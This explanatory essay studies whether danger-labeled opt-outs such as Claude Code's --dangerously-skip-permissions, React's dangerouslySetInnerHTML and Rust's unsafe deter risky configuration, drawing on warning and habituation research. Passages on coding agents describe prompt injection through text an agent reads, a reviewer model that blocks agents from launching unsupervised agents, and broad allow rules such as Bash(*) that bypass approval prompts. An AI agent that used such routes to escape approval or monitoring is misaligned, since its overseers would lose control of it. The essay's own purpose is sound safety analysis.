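# Do danger-labeled opt-outs deter risky configuration or normalize it?

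## What is a danger-labeled opt-out, and what would show that it deters?

A danger-labeled opt-out is a setting, flag, keyword or function that turns off one of a programming tool's default protections and whose name includes a warning about the risk. One example is the flag in the terminal command `claude --dangerously-skip-permissions`. The command starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which uses an AI model to edit files and run commands for programming tasks. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The flag removes nearly all of those questions.

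Developers use the opt-out because answering permission prompts takes time. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, acknowledges that a user who must approve every file write and command can't start a large task and walk away. It also warns that skipping the checks can have destructive results and should be done only in a container, virtual machine or other environment that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

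In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) described a talk he gave to Claude Code enthusiasts in San Francisco. The audience cheered his slide telling them always to use the flag, but not the one telling them never to use it. He agreed that the flag had earned its "scary name", because an attacker can hide instructions in text that the agent reads, but for the talk he called it "YOLO mode", which he considered a better name. A warning word is least likely to have stopped the people who attend a Claude Code meetup, so the cheer doesn't measure how many others the word has deterred.

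A default protection is a check that runs unless the developer does something to stop it. Tool makers add a way round it because no check can tell every safe case from every unsafe one. The official book of the programming language Rust explains this for compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run. Rust's compiler rejects code unless it has enough information to be confident that the code uses memory safely, so it turns away some valid programs along with the faulty ones. Some jobs, such as writing an operating system, are impossible within its rules. The way round is the opt-out, or escape hatch, and it comes in four main families:

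- Language keywords: Rust's `unsafe` opens a block of code in which the programmer may use five operations that the compiler forbids elsewhere.
- Library functions: React, a library for building web pages, displays a stranger's comment as plain text so that it can't run as code, while the property `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, in the list on React's *Common components* page, inserts raw HTML.
- Disable-security flags: curl, a program that transfers data to and from web addresses, verifies a server's certificate (its proof of identity) before it continues, and curl's *--insecure* option skips that step.
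- Agent modes: in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` removes the approval prompts together with the sandbox, a boundary enforced by the computer that limits which files and networks the agent can reach.

### Name, friction, scope and visibility

The designer of an opt-out settles four things, and it is easy to credit the first with the work of the other three.

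A danger label is a word in an opt-out's name that warns of risk, such as "dangerously", "unsafe" or "insecure". According to *Dangerously Set innerHTML*, a page in React's older documentation, the name `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` was "intentionally chosen to be frightening". Labels can also escalate. Even with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, Claude Code still asks before running a command that it recognizes as deleting, say, the user's whole home directory. To turn off that last prompt, a developer sets the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. But a label is often optional. curl accepts `-k` in place of `--insecure`, and in Claude Code `--permission-mode bypassPermissions` has the same effect as `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

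Friction is the effort an option requires from the user, such as typing, waiting, configuring or answering prompts. React's property takes an object with the key `__html` instead of an ordinary string, and if a developer passes a string by accident, React doesn't render it. Abramov (2018), in *Why Do React Elements Have a $$typeof Property?*, defended this awkwardness: "The fact that it's clumsy to write is a feature." The first time a user starts an interactive Claude Code session with the flag, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does, and the session doesn't start if they decline. On Linux and macOS, the program also won't start with the flag under an administrator account unless it detects that it is in a sandbox.

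Scope is how much the opt-out switches off, and for how long. Rust's keyword covers one block, and the compiler's other checks keep running inside it. curl's flag covers one command. `--dangerously-skip-permissions` covers one session, but a developer can get the same result in every session by setting `bypassPermissions` as the default mode in a personal settings file. That setting doesn't contain the word "dangerously", and Claude Code records the first acceptance of the warning dialog and skips it from then on.

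The last of the four is visibility to reviewers and search tools. Abramov wanted React's property to stand out in code reviews and audits, and software can search for it too. Biome's *noDangerouslySetInnerHtml (JavaScript)* describes a rule, on by default, that makes this code checker report each use of the property as an error. Anthropic uses flag names in a similar way. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. By default, it blocks attempts to launch another unsupervised agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, as well as commands with a guard-disabling flag like `--insecure`. The name doesn't have to be alarming for any of this to work. A search for `setRawInnerHTML`, an invented neutral name, would work just as well if the name was distinctive and developers had no shorter one to use.

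### Four things a danger label could do

A danger label deters if developers use the opt-out less than they would if it had a neutral name. This definition deliberately excludes developers who avoid the option because it is tedious to type, because an administrator has blocked it, or because they don't need it.

Normalization is the shift from seeing a practice as a risky exception to treating it as ordinary. A danger label might slow that shift, or it might speed it up if developers see the word "dangerously" every day and nothing bad happens. The nickname "YOLO mode" could be a sign that the practice has become ordinary, or that its users still know it is reckless and enjoy the joke.

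Displacement is a shift from a labeled opt-out to an unlabeled route that carries much the same risk. Claude Code's allow rules, which let the agent run a class of commands without asking, provide such a route. As Anthropic describes the approval prompt, a user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", and for a shell command Claude Code then saves a rule that holds in later sessions across the same code repository. A rule saved this way covers only what the prompt displayed, such as commands beginning with `npm test`. But a user can also write a rule by hand, including `Bash(*)`, which matches every shell command and carries no warning label. In Manual mode, an agent with that rule can do most of what the danger-labeled flag would let it do, although an allow rule still can't approve a deletion that Claude Code recognizes as aimed at the home directory. Auto mode sets aside rules as broad as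 `Bash(*)`.

In React, a developer can also bypass the label by assigning raw HTML directly to a page element's `innerHTML`, a browser property whose name contains no warning. Rust's case is harder to judge. Its official book advises programmers to wrap `unsafe` code in an ordinary function, so that callers never see the word. If the wrapper is written correctly, the risk is gone and callers don't need the label, but a mistake in it exposes every caller to an unlabeled danger. Counting `unsafe` blocks does not distinguish correct wrappers from faulty ones.

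Marking is the effect a label has when it lets reviewers find uses of an opt-out without changing how much people use it. The Rust book gives marking as a reason for the `unsafe` keyword. The five risky operations must be inside `unsafe` blocks, so a programmer tracing a memory error knows where to look. One design goal of Google's *go-safeweb*, a collection of Go libraries for writing web servers, is to make opt-outs explicit and easy to review, track and restrict. In its worked example, a company wants to tighten an access rule across all its services at once. The engineers first add an option named `unsafe.LegacyFrombulatorAccess`, which keeps the old behavior, to every existing service, and then make the strict rule the default everywhere else. They watch the marked services for perhaps 30 days, remove the option wherever nothing relied on it, and plan individual fixes for the rest. The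 company itself adds this label to code that already works, so the label isn't meant to deter anyone.

One label can have several of these effects at once, and its designer may care about only one. Evidence that "unsafe" deters nobody would count heavily against the name if the designer chose it to frighten people, but hardly at all if the designer chose it so that auditors could search for it.

### The two-name comparison

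A danger label deters developers if the same developers would use the opt-out more under another name, so evidence of deterrence has to include a comparison with another name. For a clean test, a vendor could randomly assign half its users to a version of the tool with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and the other half to one with `--universally-skip-permissions`, which is the same length and so takes equal effort to type. Both versions would have the same documentation, warning dialog (if any) and scope. Any difference in use beyond chance would then come from the one word that differs.

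A raw usage count can't show whether the label deters people. If a fifth of a tool's users run the danger-labeled flag, the share without the label might have been two fifths, or it might have been the same. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code, so most users now see far fewer permission prompts. If use of `--dangerously-skip-permissions` fell after that change, it could be because fewer people need it. A count also doesn't distinguish developers who run the flag in a disposable container, as Anthropic advises, from those who run it on a laptop that holds many passwords.

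Some tools offer the same opt-out under two names, but comparing how often developers use each one wouldn't show whether a danger label deters. Both names are available to the same people, so their choice shows which wording appeals to developers who have already decided to drop the prompts. Deterrence concerns the developers who decided against it, and they use neither name. Name length can also skew the comparison. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists `--yolo` (6 characters) as an alias for `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` (42), so if nearly everyone typed `--yolo`, its brevity would explain that as well as fear of the label. Claude Code's pair is better matched, at 30 characters for the danger-labeled flag and 35 for the plainer `--permission-mode bypassPermissions`.

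Even a clean comparison must also measure how many developers avoid approval prompts by routes that carry no danger label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups of 1,000 similar developers use a coding agent that asks for approval by default. In the first group, the opt-out has a neutral name, and 300 developers use it. In the second, it has a frightening name, and 200 use it. The label has kept 100 developers away from the flag, but 80 of those 100 still want to avoid the prompts, so they write a broad allow rule instead.

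| Invented figures | Neutral name | Frightening name |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Use the flag | 300 | 200 |
| Write a broad allow rule instead | 0 | 80 |
| Exposed by either route | 300 | 280 |

With the frightening name, use of the flag falls by a third, but the number of developers exposed falls only from 300 to 280, or just under 7%. A vendor that logged only use of the flag would see only the larger drop. The frightening name also makes exposed developers harder to find. A security team that searched for the flag would find all 300 of them with the neutral name, but only 200 of 280 with the frightening one.

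The result depends on the rules being broad. If the 80 had written narrow rules that let the agent run the project's tests and little else, most of them would be far better protected than the flag's users, and the label would have worked by steering them toward those rules. So an experimenter has to read the rules people write as well as count them.

Running the same invented comparison for longer would also separate normalization from growing need. Suppose that a year later 450 developers in the neutral group use the flag, and 300 in the group with the frightening name. Use has risen by half in both groups and is still a third lower under the frightening name, which would mean that agents have become more useful and the name deters as well as before. Now suppose the figures are 450 and 440. The name now has almost no deterrent effect, either because the practice has come to seem ordinary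 or because of habituation, the fading of attention to a warning that people see repeatedly. A vendor that offered only the frightening flag would see its use rise in both cases and could not tell which had happened.

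## Do warnings change what people do, and for how long?

Browser makers have run something close to the two-name comparison, but with full-page warnings, not flag names. Deterrence is also easier to measure in a browser. Users who see a warning have already requested the page behind it, so nearly all of them would have reached it without the warning, and most who turn back do so because of the warning. A vendor that logs use of a danger-labeled flag can't tell from those logs how many people would have used it without the label.

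### How often people turn back

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how users of Mozilla Firefox and Google Chrome responded to 25.4 million warnings. Malware warnings appear for sites that try to infect the computer, phishing warnings for sites that imitate others to steal passwords, and certificate warnings when the browser can't verify a site's identity. Users could click through all three types.

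| Warning | Firefox: clicks to continue | Firefox: click-through rate | Chrome: clicks to continue | Chrome: click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1 | 7.2% | 2 | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 1 | 9.1% | 2 | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 3 | 33.0% | 1 | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. In earlier laboratory studies, by contrast, more than half of participants usually clicked through certificate warnings. The laboratory setting probably explains some of that. In one of those studies, over 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

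Extra clicks may do little to deter people from bypassing a warning. Chrome's malware warning took one more click to bypass than Firefox's, yet Chrome users continued about three times as often. In Firefox, 85% of users who reached the last step of the certificate warning continued. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when the warning appears, and that a small extra step rarely changes their minds. But they didn't assign the number of clicks at random, and the two browsers had different users and different rules for when to warn.

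The rules for repeating a warning matter most for certificates. By default, Firefox remembered a user's exception and never warned about that certificate on that site again, while Chrome warned on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. That person clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox (50%) and nine of ten in Chrome (90%), although the exposure to risk is the same.

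There is some evidence that technical people are harder to deter. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no protection against phishing. Chrome's phishing warnings had a similar gap. But Windows users clicked through more of Chrome's malware warnings (23.5%, compared with 13.9% on Linux), and Akhawe and Felt did not directly measure users' skill, so this is weak evidence about developers.

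### Changing the words, then the layout

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a month-long experiment on pre-release versions of Chrome, designed to separate the effect of a warning's wording from that of its design. The existing certificate warning had the heading "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and a paragraph of technical explanation. The new text had the heading "Your connection is not private" and a plain sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. Some users saw the old text in the old layout, some saw the new text in the old layout, and some saw the new text in a new layout.

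People turned back from 30.9% of warnings with the old text and 32.1% with the new text in the same layout. With over 4,000 observations in each group, chance alone could explain the 1.2-point difference, and a true effect much above 3 points would be unlikely. The new layout raised the rate to 58.3%. It had a bright blue button for going back, and the link to continue was gray and appeared only after a click on "Advanced".

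This is the most relevant result for danger labels in the browser research, but it has limits. The experiment compared two warning texts and included no neutral wording. The button for continuing was also slightly larger in the group with new text and old layout, which Felt and colleagues acknowledge could have hidden a small effect of the words. The experiment does show that rewriting a warning in plainer and more threatening language can have very little effect even when changing the layout has a large one.

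The layout change added a step, but it also made the browser's recommendation visible at a glance, so it doesn't test friction alone either. Felt and colleagues estimated from earlier experiments that hiding the unsafe choice or adding steps has a benefit of 2% to 15%, depending on how complex each step is. That is more than Akhawe and Felt's comparison of malware warnings suggests, but less than the gain from the whole redesign.

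A warning can deter people even if they don't understand the danger. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers, that the computer might get malware or that a hacker might read the email. Only 37.7% of people who saw the old text picked the second, correct answer. With the new text, 49.2% did, which is about what guessing would produce.

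The improvement lasted. Among users of Chrome's regular version, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% before the redesign to 62% just after it, and was 61% several months later. Most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, though, so they had little chance to get used to it. Felt and colleagues also worried that the redesign would drive users to other browsers, because participants in an older study had asked to switch when Firefox's warning was too hard to get past. The Chrome team couldn't directly count users who switched, but it watched the help center for complaints from users who couldn't find the link and saw none.

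### Dialogs that force attention

A designer can also make people look at the dangerous detail before they can continue. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested this with online workers who believed they were reviewing games. One game site displayed what looked like a Windows dialog for installing a plugin. The publisher was listed as Microsoft for some workers and as "Miicr0s0ft" for others, a clue that the software was fake.

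The clue barely helped in the ordinary dialog, where 61% of people installed the fake and 63% installed the real one. When the publisher's name appeared in yellow on black, a color scheme taken from standards for physical warning signs, 39% installed the fake and 65% the real one. With a moving highlight and a five-second delay, 31% installed the fake and 60% the real one. At first sight, the colors had much of the same effect as the forced delay.

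Repetition changed that in another of their experiments, in which 872 people completed a five-minute task of dismissing the same dialog as often as they could. For the first half, or for 22 dialogs in some groups, only the "Yes" button worked, and the line that the designs emphasized showed how many dialogs the person had dismissed. Then the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. Of the people with the plain dialog, 14% pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared, and 61% never did. The yellow-on-black version was hardly better, at 15%, or 20% in a group that had seen it only 22 times. When the dialog made people wait, swipe across the line or retype it, between 44% and 74% pressed "No" the first time, and retyping did best. Some of that advantage may come from annoyance, since people with a slow dialog had more reason to look for a way out.

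*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) compared four rates of exposure to a dialog. With more frequent exposure, the share of people who immediately noticed a change fell to about a third.

Forcing people to pay attention to a warning also stops some who had no reason to stop. In a smaller test, a dialog asked for extra permissions for a game. With the ordinary version, 51% of people granted a dangerous request and 57% a harmless one. When the researchers made people wait ten seconds, the figures fell to 19% and 24%. The delay reduced both figures by about the same amount, so it did little to help people tell the dangerous request from the harmless one.

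### How attention fades and recovers

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from psychology. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a mental model of it. The next time, the brain automatically and unconsciously compares the warning with this model. If they match, the brain suppresses its response, and the person relies on the model instead of looking again. If they don't match, attention returns. If the person doesn't see the warning for a while, the model weakens, so the warning seems partly new again.

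An early experiment by Anderson, Vance and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity, to observe habituation to warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply when people saw a warning again, and it dropped more for security warnings than for pictures of ordinary software. The researchers concluded that habituation results naturally from how the brain works, not from laziness or carelessness.

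Vance and colleagues followed the process over five consecutive days by scanning 15 people and tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings, four times each. Half of the warnings looked the same every time. The other half varied across the four showings, with a red background in one, a warning symbol in another, and animation in two.

Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 by the fifth. Within a day, that number fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or roughly 0.76 over four showings. It rose by 0.37 overnight, so a night without warnings restored only about half of the attention lost during the day, and attention declined over the week. In the brain scans, the overnight recovery was no longer statistically significant by the fifth day.

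Varying the warnings' appearance slowed the loss to about 0.20 points per repetition, compared with 0.31 for warnings that never changed, but it didn't speed up the recovery. People also habituated less to varied warnings in two earlier experiments in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, one with 25 people in a scanner and one that tracked mouse movements on 80 people's own computers.

To measure decisions as well as eye movements, Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment with 102 students. Every weekday for three weeks, the students picked three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly controlled, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their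 credit card, and had quizzed them on the list.

Students whose warnings always looked the same and students whose warnings varied both rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, the first group rejected 55% and the second rejected 76%. Rejections fell even though students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average and still rated their concern about the permissions at about 6 out of 7 at the end. Boredom with the daily chore could explain part of the decline in both groups, but not the 21-point gap between them, because both had the same chore. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject the next risky app, although that estimate is imprecise.

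In Chrome, the most common certificate error made up 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through it more often and faster than the rarer errors. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. Another possible explanation is that users had learned from experience that the common error is usually harmless.

### A warning for developers

In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested whether warnings work on programmers. They modified PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, to print a warning whenever a program used a weak method. The warning named the file and line, described the consequences, supplied a few lines of safer code and explained how to turn it off.

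The researchers invited developers by email and through online forums, assigned them at random to the modified or the original library, and gave them two short tasks: encrypt some text, and create and store an encryption key. The analysis covers 53 developers, who averaged nearly 16 years of programming experience. The warning appeared in 11 cases, and the developer made the code secure in 8 of them (the 73% reported in the paper's abstract). In the group with the original library, the developer replaced the weak code in 1 of 22 comparable cases. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

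The size of the effect is much less certain. With only 11 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. Another five developers saw a warning and then quit the study. If all five count as failures, the success rate falls to 8 in 16. The participants were unpaid volunteers who were told to imagine users whose devices might be confiscated and hacked, which would make most programmers think about security. The warning also missed half of the insecure solutions in its own group, because it covered only certain mistakes.

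The study doesn't show how much of the warning's effect came from alarm (red text, the word "WARNING") and how much from practical help, because no group got one without the other. Several developers clearly used the help. Two copied the suggested code into the encryption task, and three more switched to the recommended cipher with a different setting. The study also doesn't show whether the effect fades with repeated exposure, because each developer was seeing the warning for the first time. Gorski and colleagues left habituation to a later field study. In their follow-up, *Listen to Developers!* (2020), Gorski, Acar and colleagues asked focus groups of 25 professional developers in total what such a message should contain, but didn't measure how long its effect lasts.

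### From a dialog to a flag's name

All of these warnings, such as browser warnings and permission lists, interrupt users, who have to deal with them before continuing. By contrast, a developer reads the name `--dangerously-skip-permissions` when looking up how to stop the prompts, and may then put it in a script or behind a short alias and never read it again. None of the experiments above tested a warning contained in a name, so their results apply to names only by inference.

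Akhawe and Felt's idea of a single decision probably applies to flags too, and it counts against the label. A developer who looks for the flag has usually started to decide before reading the word "dangerously", whereas someone who sees a browser warning was trying to reach a page and hadn't planned to take a risk. On the other hand, a warning is strongest the first time it is read, as the yellow-on-black dialog showed, and for a flag that first reading may settle everything that follows. An alias is like Firefox's stored exception, because the user decides once and isn't warned again. In Firefox, users unticked the box that made the exception permanent 21% of the time, so some people who accept a risk once still want to be asked again.

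Habituation carries over only where people keep seeing the label. A developer who hides the flag behind an alias no longer sees it, so they neither get used to the label nor are reminded by it. Someone who types the flag every morning, or reads `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` in code every day, is closer to the students with the app store, and the name's appearance can't be varied to regain their attention. A colleague who opens the script containing the flag for the first time still sees the label as new. The habituation research applies most directly to a coding agent's approval prompts, which are interrupting dialogs that many users answer all day.

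The gains from layout don't transfer to a name, because a word has no blue button or hidden link. They are relevant to Claude Code's acceptance dialog, which interrupts people and appears only once, so they have no time to get used to it. But if the dialog turns people away, the cause is the dialog rather than the word "dangerously".

A name also can't give information about the case at hand, which is what made the best of these warnings useful. The "Miicr0s0ft" dialogs helped people tell a fake from the real thing, and the PyCrypto warning identified a line of code and offered a replacement. The word "dangerously" is the same whether the option is used in a disposable container or on a laptop full of passwords. If it deters anyone, it should work more like the ten-second delay and deter careful users along with careless ones.

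## How do Rust programmers treat code marked unsafe?

Unlike a browser warning, Rust's `unsafe` keyword remains visible to anyone who later reads the code. Researchers have counted its uses across Rust's public packages and interviewed programmers who write it, so its effects are easier to study than those of most danger labels.

### What the keyword permits

Rust's compiler tracks which variable owns each value in memory and frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through references. At any moment, a value can have many references that only read it or one that can change it, but not both. Code that passes these checks can't use memory that has already been freed, read memory before anything has filled it, or let two threads change the same data at once without coordination. Rust doesn't guarantee that code is free of other bugs,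 such as memory leaks.

With the `unsafe` keyword, a programmer can do five more things:

- follow a raw pointer, which is a memory address that the compiler doesn't track
- call a function marked `unsafe`, which includes functions in C libraries
- use a global variable that the program can change
- read a field of a union, a piece of memory that can hold one of several types
- implement an `unsafe` trait, an interface whose author relies on a property that the compiler can't check

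Some programmers think the keyword does much more. *I wouldn't want my unsafe code to run my pacemaker* (Höltervennhoff, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with 26 developers who had used `unsafe`. Ten believed that it turns off some or all of the compiler's checks. Barney and Neto (2024) make the same mistake in *Unsafe Impedance* when they write that the compiler ignores all of Rust's safety rules inside the block. Developers who make this mistake may not bother with testing tools that work on unsafe code.

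The following function returns the first byte of some data, or nothing if the data is empty:

```rust
fn first_byte(data: &[u8]) -> Option<u8> {
    if data.is_empty() {
        return None;
    }
    // There is at least one byte, so this read is valid.
    Some(unsafe { *data.as_ptr() })
}
```

The expression inside the block reads the first byte through a raw pointer. The compiler can't confirm that the byte exists, but the programmer knows it does because the function returns early when the data is empty. Other programmers can call `first_byte(&message)` without typing or seeing `unsafe`. If the author deleted the emptiness check, the function would still compile, and every caller would be at risk of an invalid read without having changed their own code.

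The author could instead declare the whole function `unsafe`, and callers would have to use the keyword and take responsibility for passing valid data. This example is artificial, since safe Rust can read a first byte. A real case is the standard library's function for splitting a list into two parts that the program can change separately. The two parts never overlap, but the compiler can't verify that, so the library uses a raw pointer internally and offers callers a safe function.

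### How many packages use it, and how many depend on it

Rust programmers share code in packages called crates, mostly through a central repository, crates.io. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) analyzed the use of unsafe code in the crates available in September 2018. *How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues) repeated the basic count of unsafe use on a larger collection from January 2020. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* gives figures for May 2024.

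| Count | Crates analyzed | Contain `unsafe` themselves | Wider exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, 2018 data | 15,097 | 29% | 46% to 55% have a function that may run unsafe code; 73% contain it or depend on a crate that does |
| Astrauskas and colleagues, 2020 data | 31,867 | 23.6% | Not counted |
| Rust Foundation, 2024 data | About 127,000 | 19.1% | 34.4% directly call a crate that contains it |

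The wider figures are larger because crates build on one another. In the 2018 data, a crate depended on 12 others on average, and popular crates were more likely to contain `unsafe`, with 52.5% of the most downloaded ones using it. As a result, 38% of all crates had no `unsafe` in their own code but depended on a crate that did.

The 73% figure is based on dependencies, so it includes crates that use only the fully checked parts of a library. For the lower figure, Evans and colleagues traced which functions call which, and counted a crate only if one of its functions could run unsafe code. Some calls have no fixed target until the program runs, so the researchers calculated a range by assuming first that all of those calls were safe and then that none were. They also treated Rust's standard library as trustworthy, although it contains a lot of unsafe code. Without that assumption, nearly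 every program would count as exposed. The Rust Foundation's 34.4% covers only direct links between crates, so it doesn't show that exposure has fallen since 2018.

The share of crates containing the `unsafe` keyword fell from 29% in 2020 to 19% in 2024, but this is poor evidence that programmers have become more reluctant to use it. The number of such crates more than tripled over the same period, from 7,507 to 24,362. Astrauskas and colleagues suggest that many newer crates are applications, which rarely need `unsafe`, while the older and more popular crates provide low-level components that do. They also mention a community campaign to remove unsafe code. Among the most downloaded crates, Evans and colleagues found almost no trend over ten months: 82% had the same number of unsafe blocks at the end, 10% had more and 8% had fewer.

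Individual `unsafe` blocks are usually tiny. Astrauskas and colleagues counted the simplified instructions that the compiler produces from each block, and three quarters of blocks had 21 or fewer. For comparison, a block that calls an empty function twice has 12. But the researchers declined to conclude that programmers use `unsafe` sparingly, because unsafe statements made up at least 20% of the code in about a quarter of the crates that contained any.

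### Why programmers use it

Evans and colleagues asked Rust's forum on Reddit why people use `unsafe` and received 20 replies. Respondents could choose several reasons. Of the 20, 55% cited performance, 40% found safe Rust too restrictive, 25% found the safe alternative too long or complicated, and 10% needed `unsafe` to make their code compile. Since 55% is only 11 people and 10% is two, a different 20 respondents could easily have produced a different ranking.

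A larger survey produced a different ranking. McCormack, Dougan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust*, interviewed 19 developers and then surveyed 160 more. In the survey, 77% had used `unsafe` because they knew of no safe alternative, 47% because it was faster or saved memory, and 18% because it was easier. The first figure reflects what respondents knew, so it doesn't establish that no alternative existed. Of the respondents who gave this reason, 65% were certain at least most of the time that a safe version would be impossible. One interviewee admitted there was "probably a better way that I just don't know about yet".

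The claims about speed have weaker support. Among the 76 respondents who used `unsafe` for performance, only 46% measured the difference always or most of the time, and 36% did so sometimes or never. By contrast, one interviewee built three versions of a component with different amounts of unsafe code, found that the version with the most was the fastest, and chose the middle one as a compromise between speed and safety.

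Speed also looks less important in the code than in the surveys. Astrauskas and colleagues found that 5.9% of the unsafe calls in unsafe blocks were to functions that skip a runtime check, while 44.6% of all unsafe function definitions were links to code outside Rust, such as C libraries. These results are compatible with the surveys, since a programmer who has skipped one check for speed can truthfully give performance as a reason. Estimates of how much unsafe Rust exists to reach other languages depend on what is counted. The Rust Foundation attributes most uses of unsafe to this purpose, but Evans and colleagues found that only 22.5% of calls to unsafe functions went to C.

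These motives limit how much the keyword's name can affect how often programmers use `unsafe`. A programmer who has to call a C library from Rust must use the keyword, or a crate whose author already has, however mild or frightening its name is. The name can only affect optional uses, where a slower or more awkward safe version would also work.

### A marker for reviewers

Thirteen of the 26 developers interviewed by Höltervennhoff and colleagues described the `unsafe` keyword as a marker for places where critical bugs might occur. Eighteen said they reviewed unsafe code more thoroughly than other code, and eight would suggest a safe rewrite or do it themselves. Sixteen added comments to unsafe blocks to explain why they were safe and which conditions they relied on.

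Developers don't always give unsafe code that attention. Eight developers tested their unsafe code less often than their safe code, mostly because C libraries and hardware are difficult to test. One said that his team knew it should take more care with unsafe code but didn't do it very well in practice. Attention also faded where the keyword was common. A developer whose project used it throughout said that "it just starts to become annoying", and another had grown lazy when reviewing large batches of unsafe code. This resembles the habituation in the warning experiments, but part of the cause may be workload, since each extra block gives a reviewer more to check.

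Developers can also make the compiler reject any use of `unsafe` in a crate by adding the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`. Few of the interviewed developers worked under such a rule, or under any written policy on unsafe code. A milder setting allows exceptions, and Evans and colleagues found a library that banned the keyword and then overrode the ban for individual functions.

The `unsafe` marker is reliable mainly because the compiler requires it. Programmers rarely add it when they have a choice. For example, they can mark a trait `unsafe` to warn other programmers about a condition their code must satisfy, but the compiler never requires this. Astrauskas and colleagues found the marker on only 2.5% of trait declarations, and five crates accounted for 40% of those. They also found some experimental functions that followed a raw pointer supplied by the caller but lacked the marker. Ordinary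 Rust code could use these functions to read from an invalid address, and the library's developers confirmed the error when the researchers reported it.

Even when an unsafe block is correctly marked, it can cause errors in code outside it. *Fast Summary-based Whole-program Analysis to Identify Unsafe Memory Accesses in Rust* (Zhou, Sun and Criswell, 2023) gives the example of a program that passes a list to a C function inside an unsafe block. The function changes the list's recorded capacity from 10 items to 15 without providing more memory. Later, an ordinary line outside the block reads past the real end of the list. The researchers estimated that 30.3% of memory accesses in 12 popular programs might involve memory that unsafe code also uses. Most of those accesses are presumably harmless, but a reviewer who reads only the marked blocks would miss the line where such an error appears.

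Unsafe blocks are still a sensible place to start looking for vulnerabilities. Cui, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Is UNSAFE an Achilles' Heel?*, examined the 404 Rust vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalog up to July 2023 and traced 196 of them, nearly half, to unsafe code, though such code makes up a small part of most crates. The share may be high partly because researchers look hardest where they see the keyword. The other 208 vulnerabilities had different causes, so avoiding `unsafe` doesn't make a program secure.

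### Pressure to hide the word

The keyword's social effects are strongest among people who publish libraries. In the survey by McCormack and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they would avoid an unsafe function at least most of the time if a safe one existed. Library authors are aware of this preference. One told the interviewers that nobody really wants to use "the unsafe heavy ones", and another expected users to blame the library for errors even when the users had broken its stated rules. Of the survey respondents, 88% had published a safe interface over unsafe code.

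This pressure can reduce risk. If one expert writes and tests a difficult piece of code, thousands of other programmers don't have to write their own versions. Thirteen developers interviewed by Höltervennhoff and colleagues used crates to avoid writing `unsafe` themselves. But the pressure also gives library authors a reason to remove the word from an interface before they are sure they have removed the danger. Many library authors interviewed by McCormack and colleagues were uncertain whether their safe interfaces were sound in every situation. When survey respondents put a safe interface over unsafe code, 58% included runtime checks at least most of the time, and 29% did so only sometimes or never. Some interfaces don't need such checks, because Rust's type system already enforces the conditions.

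In the same survey, 88% of respondents checked their dependencies' unsafe code only sometimes or never. Sixteen of the 26 developers in the earlier interviews chose crates by reputation, usually judged by downloads. This offers weak protection because the most downloaded crates are also the most likely to contain `unsafe`. Cargo-geiger could help by reporting unsafe code in a project's dependencies, but only about 11% of the survey's respondents had used it. Whether hiding the keyword amounts to displacement therefore depends on wrappers that users seldom check.

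According to Evans and colleagues, the web framework Actix contained more than 100 unsound uses of `unsafe`, through which ordinary code could trigger memory errors. The Rust community discovered these and fixed some of them only after a worried user posted about the problem online in 2018. Actix was already popular by then, so the keyword had not deterred its developers or prompted its users to check the code. Once someone did check, critics could use the keyword to find specific lines to examine. A year after the post, Actix still contained unsafe code that raised the same concerns.

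Six of the developers whom Höltervennhoff and colleagues interviewed recalled a backlash against a web framework that used `unsafe` heavily. The dispute became personal and ended with the framework's developer quitting open source. The researchers don't name the framework, but the description fits the 2020 dispute over actix-web. One interviewee remembered "only chaos, death, and destruction". An episode that six interviewees remembered could well make other developers more careful about `unsafe`, but it could also make them more eager to keep the word out of sight. The interviews aren't enough to distinguish the two effects.

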